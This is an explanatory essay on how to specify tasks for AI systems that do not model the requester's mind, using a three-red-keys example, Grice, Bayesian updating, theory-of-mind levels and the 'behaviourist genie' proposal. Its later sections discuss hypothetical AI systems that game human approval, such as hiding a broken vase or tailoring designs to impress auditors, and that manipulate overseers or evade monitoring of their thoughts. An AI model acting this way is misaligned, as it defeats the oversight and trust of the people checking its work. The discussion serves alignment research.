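# Specifying tasks for AI systems that do not model the requester's mind

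## What it takes to specify a task

Task specification means telling a machine what to do in enough detail that it does what the person wanted and not something else the instruction also allows. The problem arises with household and factory robots, software agents that manage files and messages, and any AI system that takes instructions in ordinary language. People rarely notice it when instructing each other, because the listener works out what the speaker wants. Some AI safety researchers have proposed systems that know a great deal about the physical world but little or nothing about human minds. Such a system would need another way to determine what it is being asked to do.

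A person at a table can see three red keys on a shelf across the room and tells a robot to fetch "the red key". The request specifies that the robot should bring one red key, rather than a blue key, all three red ones or the mug beside them. It leaves open which red key to bring, whether to put it in the person's hand or on the table, and what the robot may knock over on the way. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same case in a computer puzzle. Keys open doors of the same colour, gems lie behind the doors, and a player who wants the yellow gem asks for a red key when three are available.

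### Task, specification, ambiguity

The requester is the person who wants the job done and gives the instruction. A task, on the simplest account, is a set of outcomes that count as doing the job. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026), a study of robots in unfamiliar surroundings, gives a formal version of this account. In it, S is the set of all possible states of the robot and its surroundings. Each instruction ℓ has a subset of goal states, S^ℓ ⊆ S, which the robot cannot observe directly. For the request at the table, the goal states are those in which the requester has the key they wanted. The words alone also fit states in which the requester has either of the other two keys.

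A set of good outcomes can be too little to specify a task, because it doesn't rank the outcomes outside it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward), raises the objection that identifying only the best behaviour treats an agent that walks into a fire the same as one that never leaves its starting point. The paper offers three richer ways to define a task, which are a set of acceptable policies (a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation), a partial ordering of policies from better to worse, and a partial ordering of whole sequences of events. The orderings matter in the keys example too, since most requesters would rather get the wrong key than a broken shelf. A task specification is whatever the requester gives the machine to determine which outcomes count, and it may be a sentence, a formula or a demonstration.

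A request is ambiguous when it has more than one possible reading, given what the machine can observe. Definitions differ slightly. *CATWAY* (2026), a study of robot decisions in a production cell and on a mobile robot, defines an ambiguous instruction as one with two or more admissible readings that lead to different actions. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) defines it as one where the robot must either guess dangerously or ask before it can finish safely. If a robot is asked for a key and there are three identical copies, the request is ambiguous under the first definition, because reaching for each copy is a different action, but not under the second, because guessing is harmless.

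Ambiguity should be distinguished from vagueness and uncertainty, and Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, complain that roboticists often confuse them. "Clean this table thoroughly" is vague because "thoroughly" has no sharp boundary. "Pick up the toy car from under the table" leaves a robot uncertain if the car is out of its view, but the robot can resolve that by looking. The request for the keys is ambiguous, and examining all three would not tell the robot which one the requester wants.

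A request can be ambiguous even when the robot carries it out correctly. A robot that picks one of the three keys at random will be right a third of the time, but the request is equally ambiguous every time.

### Four sources of ambiguity

In the case of the keys, several objects fit the description. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) includes requests like this among 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, each paired with a photograph. One example is an order to move "the wooden block" when the scene contains several distinguishable wooden blocks. Six vision-language models (systems that take in both images and text) held back on only 2.6% of such requests and mostly just chose one of the objects. When the object was missing, they held back on 41.3%. This looks more like a habit than an inability. In a smaller test on two models, a prompt that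 presented holding back as a legitimate response raised the overall rate of holding back for one of them, a Google robot planner, from 18.2% to 90.8%.

A description can also be wrong. In *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, the philosopher Keith Donnellan (1966) considers the order "Bring me the book on the table" when the only book around is beside the table. If the speaker had a certain book in mind and used the description to point it out, a helper can bring the one beside the table and ask whether it was the one meant, and it may well be. But if the speaker had instead been told that there was a book on a prized antique table, where nothing should ever be put, the order cannot be obeyed, because there is no book on the table. The two cases differ only in what the speaker had in mind, which is a problem for a machine that may not consider it.

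An underspecified instruction omits a detail that the task needs. The requester who wants a key, for example, has not said where to put it. *CATWAY* lists several kinds of gap, including a missing setting with no safe default, a vague destination, and an unspecified order of steps. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a person puts three plates on a dinner table and asks for "the forks and knives" without giving a number. Three of each is the obvious answer, but it has to be inferred from the plates and from knowing what people do with plates. In the robot dialogues reproduced in *Consequences and Factors of Stylistic Differences in Human-Robot Dialogue* (2018), missing information and unclear reference are separate kinds of miscommunication. Supplying the missing detail repairs the first, and a better description repairs the second.

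The last source, and the hardest to see, is that a stated goal leaves out side conditions everyone takes for granted. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every possible disruption. They suggest the designer should have asked for something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

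Software agents face the same difficulty. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested sixteen models on 205 simulated phone tasks such as "Delete old documents to free up space", where the user plainly does not want to lose current projects or files that have no backup. The best model, from around the start of 2026, met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. This figure does not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the test included only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, and the models could not ask the user anything. It does show that a model can follow explicit instructions well and still miss requirements the user didn't think to mention.

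These sources differ in how easily a machine can detect them. A machine with no idea of the requester's purposes can still detect ambiguity by counting the red keys. Yeke and colleagues found their ambiguous cases this way, using one model to describe each photograph and a fixed rule to find classes of object that appeared more than once with nothing visible to single one out. The machine can also detect a missing destination if its fetch command has a blank for one. It can detect a wrong description only when nothing fits it. If the requester calls an orange key red and there is a red key on the shelf, the instruction is clear to the machine, which brings the wrong one. The machine can't detect the problem with the vase from the instruction to move the box, because nothing in that instruction refers to the vase.

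### What is said and what is implied

The standard account of how people cope with this comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice distinguishes what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implies, which can go well beyond it. For example, a man standing by his stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him, "There is a garage round the corner." She has said only that a garage is nearby, but she has implied that, as far as she knows, it is open and has petrol to sell, because otherwise the remark would be no use to him.

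Grice thought that listeners can work out what a speaker means from what she says because they take conversation to be a joint effort. Under his cooperative principle, each party should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires, and more specific maxims call for enough information, truth, relevance and clarity. Roughly, the listener has no reason to think the speaker has stopped cooperating, and she could be cooperating only if she also thought something she hasn't said. She knows the listener can work this out and has done nothing to prevent it, so the listener concludes that she is implying it. Grice thought people have the same expectations when they do things together without talking. If I am mending a car and need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, not two or six.

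In the key example, the requester said "the red key", as if there were only one to consider. A cooperative speaker who could see all three would say that only if they thought the choice was obvious. Perhaps the requester has just found the shed door locked, in which case they want the shed key. The listener resolves the ambiguity by considering what the speaker is trying to do.

Grice's technical term for this, implicature, covers only statements, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* treats the corresponding uses of questions and orders as similar in many important ways. His theory of meaning covers orders directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, someone who means "Close the door" as an order intends the hearer to form the intention of closing it, partly because the hearer recognises that this is what the speaker wants. If that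 is right, fully understanding an order requires understanding something about the mind of the person who gave it, which a machine with no access to minds cannot do.

A fair objection is that hardly anyone consciously goes through Grice's steps, and some of what he attributed to reasoning may be habit. People hear "Could you close the door?" as a request without wondering why anyone would ask about their abilities. Lepore and Stone, whose 2015 book the encyclopedia cites, argue that linguistic rules govern most or perhaps all of what Grice attributed to inference. A machine could follow a rule for "Could you" without any theory of the speaker, but it is much less clear what rule would pick out the shed key. How far rules can replace a theory of the speaker depends largely on how much of what people imply is regular enough to write down beforehand.

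### Weighing the possibilities

Bayesian updating is a way of doing the listener's reasoning with numbers. It starts with a share of belief for each possibility (the prior) and multiplies each share by the chance of seeing the evidence if that possibility were true (the likelihood). It then divides each result by their total, so that the shares again add up to one. In symbols, P(key | evidence) = P(evidence | key) × P(key) ÷ P(evidence).

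Suppose the three red keys open a desk, a cupboard and a shed, and that the desk key alone has a brass tag. A person who wanted the desk key would probably mention the tag, so "the red key" is a less likely thing for that person to say. The requester then puts on a coat. With invented but reasonable numbers, the shares move like this:

| Key | Share at the start | Chance of saying "the red key" if this is the one wanted | Share after the words | Chance of putting on a coat if this is the one wanted | Share after the coat |
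|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk (tagged) | 1/3 | 0.2 | 1/9 | 0.1 | 1/37 |
| Cupboard | 1/3 | 0.8 | 4/9 | 0.1 | 4/37 |
| Shed | 1/3 | 0.8 | 4/9 | 0.8 | 32/37 |

With the words as evidence, the products are about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.27. Dividing each by their sum, 0.6, gives probabilities of 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. Adding the coat as evidence raises the probability of the shed key to 32/37, or about 86%.

The inference depends entirely on the two columns of chances, which are claims about how someone with a given aim would talk and behave. Together they form a small mind model, a representation of the requester's goals, beliefs or intentions that the machine uses to interpret a request. A literal interpreter, which acts on what an instruction says without modeling why the speaker chose it, can use only the fact that all three keys are red. It assigns the same chance to each key, so each key's share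 stays at a third.

*Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) gives a case where it helps to ask why the speaker chose those words. The instruction was to walk along a blue carpet and pass two objects. A program without a model of the speaker passed two objects, as instructed, but carried on to the wrong place. Another program stopped earlier because it inferred that a speaker who wanted it to go that far would have said "go to the sofa". The gain from this kind of inference can be large. On thirty puzzles that Tan and colleagues designed to test it, their goal-inferring program chose its help with a precision of 0.97, against 0.65 for the better of two literal interpreters. But the inference can also mislead. If the requester put on the coat because the room was cold, the robot is now 86% sure of something false.

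### What else could close the gap

Suppose the machine isn't allowed to fill in those columns. It can know everything about keys, locks and shelves, but it can't reason about what the requester is trying to do or why they worded the request as they did. What else can narrow the three keys to one, and who has to do the narrowing?

One option is a fixed convention, where people agree beforehand which signal means which task, whoever makes the request. Numbering every hook is an example. With a formal specification, the requester or an engineer writes the condition to be met, such as "key 2 is in the tray, and the glass on the shelf is still upright", in a language with exact rules of meaning. In a demonstration, the requester does the task or guides the robot through it, and the machine generalises from the recording. A legible interface shows the requester how the machine has interpreted the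 request, for instance by highlighting one of the keys on a screen, so that the requester can correct it before the arm moves.

Each of these moves the work to someone else. Someone has to number the hooks in advance, and every requester afterwards has to remember the numbers. With a formal specification, somebody has to think of the glass before the robot does anything. A demonstration is easy to give, but someone still has to decide whether the lesson was to take that particular key or whichever key hangs on the left. With the interface, the requester has to do the checking. This should catch a wrong key, but it will catch a danger to the vase only if the display includes the vase and the requester is looking.

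## What counts as modelling the requester's mind

In the keys example, the mind model is two columns of numbers, so it is easy to see what a ban on mind models would remove. In a working robot, somebody would have to decide which parts count as a model of the requester. Psychologists have argued over much the same question for almost fifty years, mostly about chimpanzees and infants.

Premack and Woodruff (1978) defined a theory of mind as the ability to attribute mental states, such as purposes, knowledge and beliefs, to oneself and others. They called it a theory because it assumes states that nobody can observe directly and can be used to predict behaviour. They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah videotapes of a person struggling to get at some bananas, each followed by two photographs, only one of which showed a solution. She picked the right photograph in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff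 thought she assumed that the person wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. But she might have recognised only what the person wanted and then picked what she would do herself, which would require attributing a purpose to the person but no knowledge or belief. Or she might just have known how such scenes usually continue.

### Five levels

A robot that brings the right key raises the same question, since it may have represented a lot about the requester or nothing. The table distinguishes five levels of modelling, using the example of the requester who wants one of three red keys. Banning any level also bans the levels above it.

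| Level | What the machine represents | How it might choose a key | What a ban starting here would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the requester | It takes the nearest red key, whoever asks. | Nothing, since there is nothing to forbid |
| 1 | A record of the requester's past behaviour | It brings the shed key because this person has always handed back the other two. | Keeping a history of what individual people did, including their corrections |
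| 2 | The requester's goals | It sees the requester tug at the locked shed door and brings the shed key. | Working out what the person is trying to achieve |
| 3 | The requester's beliefs | Someone moved the shed key from hook 1 to hook 3 while the requester was out. The requester asks for "the key on hook 1", and the robot brings the one on hook 3. | Working out what the person thinks is true, which may differ from the facts |
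| 4 | How the requester models the machine | It realises that the requester thinks it can't make out the brass tag on the desk key. | Working out what the person expects the machine to see, know or do |

Ordinary conversation, as Grice described it, depends on level 4, because speakers count on listeners to work out what they leave unsaid. Level 4 also affects the calculation in the key example. If the requester thinks the robot can't make out the brass tag, they have no reason to mention it, so the words "the red key" are no longer evidence against the desk key.

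Other scales use different numbers. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024), a paper on language models, uses a scale that counts only the nesting of one agent's beliefs about another. The scale starts at −1, for an agent that considers only its own way of acting, so an agent at 0 already models someone else.

### Where mind-reading begins

Whether level 2 involves minds depends on what a goal is. Csibra and Gergely's *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) gives two answers to why the chicken crossed the road: to get to the other side, and because it wanted to be on the other side. The second answer refers to the chicken's mind, but the first can explain the crossing by the place alone. Gergely and Csibra's *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) calls this way of explaining actions the teleological stance and proposes that one-year-olds use it.

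Gergely's talk to roboticists, *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, describes one of the experiments behind the proposal. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle repeatedly jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle, until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. The infants looked longer when the small circle made the familiar jump than when it took a new, straight path. Other infants, who had seen the same jumps but with the obstacle never in the way, looked equally long at both. Gergely concludes that infants expect an action to reach its outcome by the most efficient means the situation allows. Given any two of the action, the outcome and the physical constraints, they can infer the third.

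A robot could do this with the shed. The requester is tugging at a locked door, so an open shed is the outcome that would make sense of the tugging. The calculation doesn't include a desire. If a mind model includes any representation of the requester's goals, this robot has one, though Gergely would not call it mind-reading. The method is limited to the facts. If the door is unlocked but opens inwards, the tugging makes no sense, and the robot cannot represent that the requester thinks the door is locked.

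Belief also has a simpler substitute, which Butterfill and Apperly (2013) call registration. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* defines it as a relation between a person, an object and a place. A person registers an object where they last encountered it, and they encounter it, roughly, when it is close enough, well lit and not behind anything opaque. People are then assumed to act as if an object is where they register it, even if it has since moved. Butterfill and Apperly compare using this substitute to avoiding poison by smell. Someone who has never heard of toxins but refuses food that smells foul will avoid a lot of toxic food.

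This is enough to handle the keys that changed hooks. The robot keeps a table of where each person last saw each key. When the requester asks for the key on hook 1, the table shows that they last saw the shed key there, so the robot fetches the shed key from hook 3. With the same table, the robot would pass many of the tests that psychologists use to check whether someone understands false beliefs. But the table couldn't represent a belief about something that never existed, such as the requester's belief in a fourth red key for the garage.

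Butterfill and Apperly note that whether the table amounts to a theory of mind depends on what a theory of mind requires. The table doesn't qualify if the requirement is representing representations, as some psychologists hold. It does if the requirement is only a variable that links what someone has encountered to what they do and plays some of the roles of a mental state. In *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?"* (2013), Zawidzki suspects that they see the difference between tracking beliefs and representing them as one of degree, so that tracking gradually becomes representing as it works in more situations. He objects that, if so, it is no longer clear how experiments could distinguish their view from others. A difference of degree would also make a ban harder to draft, because a robot could cross the line through gradual improvement, without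 any single change that marked the crossing.

Chimpanzees may be in this middle ground. Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand the goals of others, and what others see and know, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs. Tomasello (2022) says in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* that the question is still controversial. The five levels have no separate place for knowing what someone has seen. For a robot that takes requests, a table of who saw what serves the same purpose as a belief, so this knowledge fits naturally at level 3.

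The philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory of the intentional stance would make these internal details much less important. According to the summary in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2026), ascribing a belief means interpreting someone's behaviour without claiming anything about what is in their head, and the ascription is accurate if it predicts the behaviour. Dennett's point is about whoever has the beliefs, but it could also apply to the robot. If the best way to predict the robot is to suppose that it keeps track of what the requester thinks, then it does keep track of this, whether it contains a table or a neural network. A ban on modelling the requester's mind would then have to cover certain abilities, whatever produces them.

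### Behaviour-reading and mind-reading

Some psychologists doubt that any behaviour can show mind-reading. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, discuss an experiment in which a subordinate chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for hidden food. The subordinate went for the food more often if the dominant had not watched the experimenter hide it, which suggests that the subordinate knew what the dominant knew. Povinelli and Vonk reply that the subordinate could instead have followed a rule about behaviour, avoiding food if the dominant was present and facing it when it was hidden. They think the problem is general, because a mind-reader has to infer mental states from something observable, and the same prediction could be made directly from the observation. Better controls don't help, because they always rely on some other observable difference.

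Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, writes the two explanations as chains. A mind-reader infers a cognitive state cs from an observable situation s, and a behaviour b from cs (s → cs → b), while a behaviour-reader infers b directly from s (s → b). Anyone who knows the longer chain also knows the shorter one, so no single experiment can rule out behaviour-reading. Halina accepts this but considers it a problem for any theory that mentions unobservable things, and argues that many experiments together can rule it out. Chimpanzees treat a person as unable to see food when that person faces away, closes their eyes or stands behind an opaque barrier. The person can't see the food in any of these situations, and one variable for this explains all the results. A behaviour-reader needs a different rule for each situation, and the sceptics tend to supply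 the rule only after the experiment.

Povinelli and Vonk suggested another solution. A chimpanzee would try on two buckets, a red one that blocks its view and a blue one that it can see through. It would then meet two people wearing the buckets, and the researchers would record which person it gestured to. Because it had never seen anyone else behave with such a bucket on, it would have no rule about their behaviour to apply. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 47 apes in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. Some of the apes knew a barrier to be opaque, while others knew a version that looked the same from a distance to be see-through. All the apes watched a video in which an actor hid behind the barrier while another character took an object out of its box and removed it from the scene. Only the apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked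 longer at the box where the actor would wrongly expect to find the object.

This is some evidence for mind-reading, but not much. The comparison uses data from 30 apes, and the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result for dogs.

A machine that fails a test of mind-reading may have failed only that version of the test. Halina recounts that in the 1990s Povinelli and a colleague had chimpanzees choose which of two people to beg from, and the animals mostly ignored whether each person could see them. Chimpanzees did better when later experimenters presented one person at a time. Engineers have the advantage of being able to look inside a machine, and they would need to, because neither passing nor failing such tests settles whether it has a model of minds. If a ban is meant to prevent manipulation,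 however, the distinction may not matter, because a machine with enough rules about how people behave could be nearly as dangerous as one with a model of their minds.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a robot stacks coloured blocks on request and follows its programmer's rule, "if no colour is given, repeat the last colour". The last colour often matches the one the requester has in mind. Under a definition that Halina takes from Povinelli's side of the dispute, mind-reading requires only a variable that reliably varies with someone's mental state, so that the state can be inferred from it. The rule might well meet this definition, which seems wrong. It fails Halina's further requirement of working across different kinds of evidence, because if the last block was red and the requester is holding up a blue one, the robot still adds a red block. The rule is also the same for everyone and stores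 only the last instruction, so it belongs at level 0. The programmer presumably had a theory about why people leave colours out, but the robot doesn't have it.

A count of how often one speaker's omissions misled the machine is harder to classify. Suppose Ana and Ben each left out the colour twenty times, and repeating the last colour was wrong six times for Ana and never for Ben. The robot could ask Ana what colour she wants and stack for Ben without asking. The count is a level 1 record of past behaviour and contains no goals or beliefs, but it may be a proxy for a belief. Perhaps Ana assumes that the robot can see the drawing on her desk, which would be a level 4 explanation. If someone mounted a camera over the desk, a robot with this explanation could stop asking at once, while a robot with only the count would keep asking until enough new cases outweighed the old ones.

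The last case is a program that predicts whether a person will approve of an outcome but has no variable for belief. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on AI safety, counts a highly accurate predictor of yes-or-no approval as a human model, which seems right. If the robot breaks the vase and the pieces end up behind a mug, the requester may glance at the shelf, not see them, and approve. To predict that approval, the program has to be sensitive to what the requester can see. If it also predicts correctly when the pieces are under a cloth or the light is off, it is doing what Halina requires of a chimpanzee, whatever its designers named its variables. But a predictor that has learned only that one person likes keys on the left side of the table is little more than a record of that preference. The level such a program reaches depends on how varied the cases are that it predicts correctly.

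### Traces of people in tasks and text

A machine can also learn about people when nobody intends it to. *Thoughts on Human Models* calls this the problem of implicit human models. A public transport system is for people, so it is hard to specify the task of designing one without modelling them at all. Even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever set them, and so does the shelf of keys. If the shed key hangs nearest the door and most of its paint has worn off, a machine that knows only about objects could conclude that this key leaves its hook more often than the others. It could then easily start bringing that key whenever the request is ambiguous.

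The text that language models learn from is full of such traces, because people constantly write about what others want, believe and misunderstand. A model that learns to continue this text has to learn something about these things, but researchers disagree about how much. According to Wagner and colleagues, some report that models newer than GPT-3 pass false-belief tests, while others find that slight changes to a test can alter the results. Wagner and colleagues also asked several OpenAI models how many layers of belief about belief a question involved. GPT-3.5 Turbo struggled with this, but GPT-4o, which is now an old model, was nearly perfect. They don't regard such results as proof of a theory of mind, because the questions make it obvious that beliefs matter, and a model may still not consider them when nothing prompts it to. Such a model would still have trouble meeting a ban on having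 mind models, because it has the knowledge whether or not it uses it.

A robot that runs on a language model is not at level 0 just because its prompt tells it to take instructions literally. It may follow instructions literally and still have the knowledge it needs for levels 2 to 4. Removing that knowledge after training would require finding it first, and behavioural tests alone could not show that it was gone.

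A trained system can probably do without a mind model if its vocabulary is small, but it is much harder to see how it could do so and still understand whatever people say to it. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that an AI trained in a program-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. In such a world a robot could learn how keys turn and how glasses fall, but it would not learn English. Someone would have to connect words such as "red" and "key" to objects by hand, or with a small set of examples.

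### What a ban could cover

The best-known proposal of this kind allows some models of minds. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an AI that is very good with material objects and technology but models minds in no more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name refers to the behaviourist psychologists of B. F. Skinner's day, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people. The entry also considers an exception that would let the AI model some of its programmers' intentions, though not well enough to manipulate the programmers, so the proposal might permit part of level 2.

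Enforcement would be difficult. According to Arbital, the designers might need to reliably detect every attempt by the AI to model a human or anything that humans partly affect, which would include the worn key on the shelf. Enforcement is easier for a system whose algorithms are all known, because the approved class can be whatever its engineers put in, and people can check each new subject before the system models it. But if the system needs a new model of some human activity every second, as in the entry's scenario, the checkers will struggle to keep up.

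Level 4 is probably the easiest to rule out in such a system, since the engineers can leave out any representation of what the requester expects of the machine. They can also leave out most of level 3. Attributing beliefs freely takes a lot of knowledge about people, because the same behaviour fits many possible beliefs. Apperly and colleagues illustrate this with a standard test in which a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. Most people older than four or five say he will look in the blue cupboard, but he might look in the green one if he knows his mother likes to keep food there. People agree on the answer because they share assumptions about such stories, which a robot would have to learn. A table of who last saw what requires much less knowledge, so the approved class could include it and exclude the rest.

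Goals are harder to exclude. A robot that shares a room with people has to predict where they will walk, and predicting that someone is heading for the shed is already close to attributing a goal. Engineers could confine these predictions to a separate model that helps the robot keep out of people's way and doesn't affect how it interprets requests. Level 1 is easy to ban by deleting the records, but the robot would then repeat mistakes the requester had already corrected, and a list of the keys someone has asked for reveals little about their mind.

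A ban could therefore plausibly start at level 3, allowing simple goals, or at level 2, allowing only rules and records. Under a ban starting at level 2, the system has to determine the task from the requester's conventions, specifications, demonstrations and corrections, without inferring what the requester wants. Either version could work for a system that engineers build from known parts, and perhaps for one that learns in a generated world. For a system built on a language model, a ban could cover only the use of what the model has learned about minds, and engineers would have trouble showing that the system had complied.

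## The arguments for and against barring mind models

Barring mind models would make a machine less useful, as the example of the three red keys shows. Its proponents think this loss may be worth accepting in very capable systems, because a machine that knows enough about people to work out what they want may also know enough to deceive them. Their argument is mostly reasoning about machines that did not yet exist, so readers have to judge it more by its logic than by experiments.

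### The behaviourist genie

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "genie" for an AI that carries out orders rather than pursuing long-term goals on its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons a genie might be easier to make safe. Each order has a limited scope, so the genie can finish it with limited effort, and it can ask its user questions before and during the work. Someone still has to explain that a cancer cure must not kill the patients, but that should be easier than giving the genie a complete account of what is good.

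The behaviourist genie adds the cap on mind models. Arbital lists several dangers that seem to require a good model of minds, including deceiving or manipulating the programmers, reasoning about distant hostile superintelligences, and self-improvement, which requires the AI to understand its own mind. The cap alone might reduce all of these dangers, and Arbital counts it among the few known restrictions that might make an AI safer while leaving it able to do something important, such as inventing nanotechnology.

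The entry acknowledges that the genie would still need most of the other safety work, including corrigibility, which is roughly a willingness to accept correction. It adds that the restriction would block some obvious ways of teaching a machine what people value, even when the machine only has to carry out a command. The designers of a machine that could build almost anything would therefore lose some of the best-known ways of telling it what to build.

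### Independent audits

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a fuller case in *Thoughts on Human Models* in 2019. They imagine engineers who have built an artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle a very wide range of tasks, and want it to design the public transport for a new city. The engineers think they have solved the safety problems but aren't sure. They run the system in isolation on data from a made-up city, and then from stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments and measurements in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the engineers should then run the system on the real city and build what it proposes.

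Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends partly on whether the system models people. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The engineers want a good design, but they can only check whether a design looks good to them, with limited time and information.
2. If the system knows about transport and nothing about people, it has no way to aim at what impresses the engineers. A design that looks good probably looks good because it is good.
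3. If the system models people, it can also win approval by suiting the design to its judges. The engineers should expect this to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one.
4. The engineers' own judgement cannot reliably catch such a design, because their judgement is what the system has modelled.
5. Their approval is therefore weaker evidence when the system models people.

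They compare this to an exam, where a mark reflects what a student knows if the student has studied the subject, but increasingly reflects skill at exams if the student has studied only past papers. On a smaller scale, a robot that can predict when the requester will approve might learn to hide the pieces of a broken vase behind the mug.

This example uses invented numbers to show what must be true for the argument to hold. Suppose 90% of every system's good designs pass the engineers' inspection, but the systems differ in what share of their designs are good and what share of their bad designs pass.

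| System | Share of its designs that are good | Share of its bad designs that pass | Chance that a design that passes is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models people | 60% | 80% | 63% |
| Does not model people, designs equally well | 60% | 20% | 87% |
| Does not model people, designs less well | 30% | 20% | 66% |

If the two systems are equally skilled, the one that doesn't model people is much the better choice. But a system that knows nothing about passengers will probably design public transport less well, and in the last row this lower skill removes nearly all of the advantage. The inspection is still much more informative for that system, raising the chance of a good design from 30% to 66%, compared with 60% to 63% for the system that models people. How much a ban helps therefore depends on how much it reduces skill, which the essay doesn't estimate.

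A ban would not make the audit fully independent either. If the engineers reject a bad design, adjust the system and try again, they will gradually favour versions whose faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when the engineers step in, whereas a system that models people can apply it throughout its search for a design.

### Bugs and manipulation

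Kumar and Garrabrant's next argument assumes that the engineers have a correct theory of how to build a safe system but make mistakes in carrying it out. The system they build will then differ somewhat from the one they intended, so they should want every nearby design to be safe too. A bug changes how the system's behaviour depends on its knowledge, and the behaviour is likely to be worse if that knowledge includes what people care about. The toy example is a system that, because of a sign error, pursues the opposite of its intended goal without limit. The result is probably less terrible if the intended goal was about solving puzzles than if it was about human welfare.

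Bugs could also lead a system to break into secure computers, hide what it is doing or manipulate the people in charge. A psychological model makes all of this easier because it lets the system predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Even if a system correctly cares about human values, poor security could let an outsider extract concessions from it by threatening the things people value.

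Kumar and Garrabrant also raise two worries that are more speculative. The first is what Bostrom calls mind crime, the mistreatment of beings that a computation brings into existence. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. The second is that a system built to predict people, who have goals, might develop parts with goals of their own. They think modelling humans makes this only slightly more likely.

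By 2021 Garrabrant had come to rely mainly on a different argument. If engineers can partly see what a system is thinking about, they might be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but it would be much harder to tell honest thoughts about people from plans to manipulate them. A ban on all thoughts about people would therefore be easier to monitor. This improves on the argument from bugs because it doesn't assume that modelling people leads a system to manipulate them. However, it does require tools that can show what a system is thinking about, and a system that has learned from human text would break the ban constantly.

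### Oversight of how the system thinks

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher then at DeepMind, debated this with Garrabrant in 2021. His main objection was that a ban would also rule out much of human oversight of the system's thinking. A system trained to do physics need not learn much about people if they reward it only for correct results. But it might reach those results by reasoning that nobody would endorse, so many safety plans also have people judge the reasoning. Nobody has a neat rule for good reasoning that doesn't depend on people. The judgements therefore carry a lot of information about the judges, and a system that learns to satisfy them will learn about people. Shah suggested that judging the reasoning might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, a figure he said he had made up. It would make little difference in sales or marketing, where the task is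 already about people.

The objection is awkward for supporters of a ban, who also want people to catch a system's errors. Under a ban, engineers can trust their inspection of the finished design more, but they have less influence over how the system arrives at it. Garrabrant accepted that a system left to discover its own way of reasoning might end up with one that people find alien and hard to follow. He thought this risk and the risk of manipulation were too different to compare directly. He wanted more work on systems that don't model people because researchers had neglected them, though he gave them only a small chance of being enough. Shah thought that chance too small to justify much effort and preferred to improve oversight.

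Shah also doubted that the protection would last. A system somewhat more capable than people might be safer if it knew nothing about them. A far more capable one, if it had goals of its own, might seek more resources, discover that people control them, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on a ban forever. Shah liked the idea of steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which would provide some of the benefit without a ban.

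The objection is strongest against systems that learn how to reason. Engineers who assemble a robot from known parts can inspect its reasoning without training it on their approval, so they give up less oversight by leaving out models of people.

Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, made two earlier objections in the comments on Arbital. He thought it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that people could control only until it started thinking about them, and he would take such behavior as a sign of a deep fault that would cause trouble in some other way. The argument from bugs partly answers the second objection. On that argument, the first systems will have faults nobody has found, and barring mind models is meant to limit the damage. The argument does not address the loss of usefulness,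 much of which comes from the difficulty of specifying tasks.

### The argument that specification will fail

The case against a ban, as far as it concerns specification, has three premises:

1. Requests leave the task open.
2. What closes the gap is knowledge of what the requester wants.
3. Only a mind model supplies that knowledge in time.

If all three are true, a machine without a mind model will often do the wrong task, however much information it has about the physical world.

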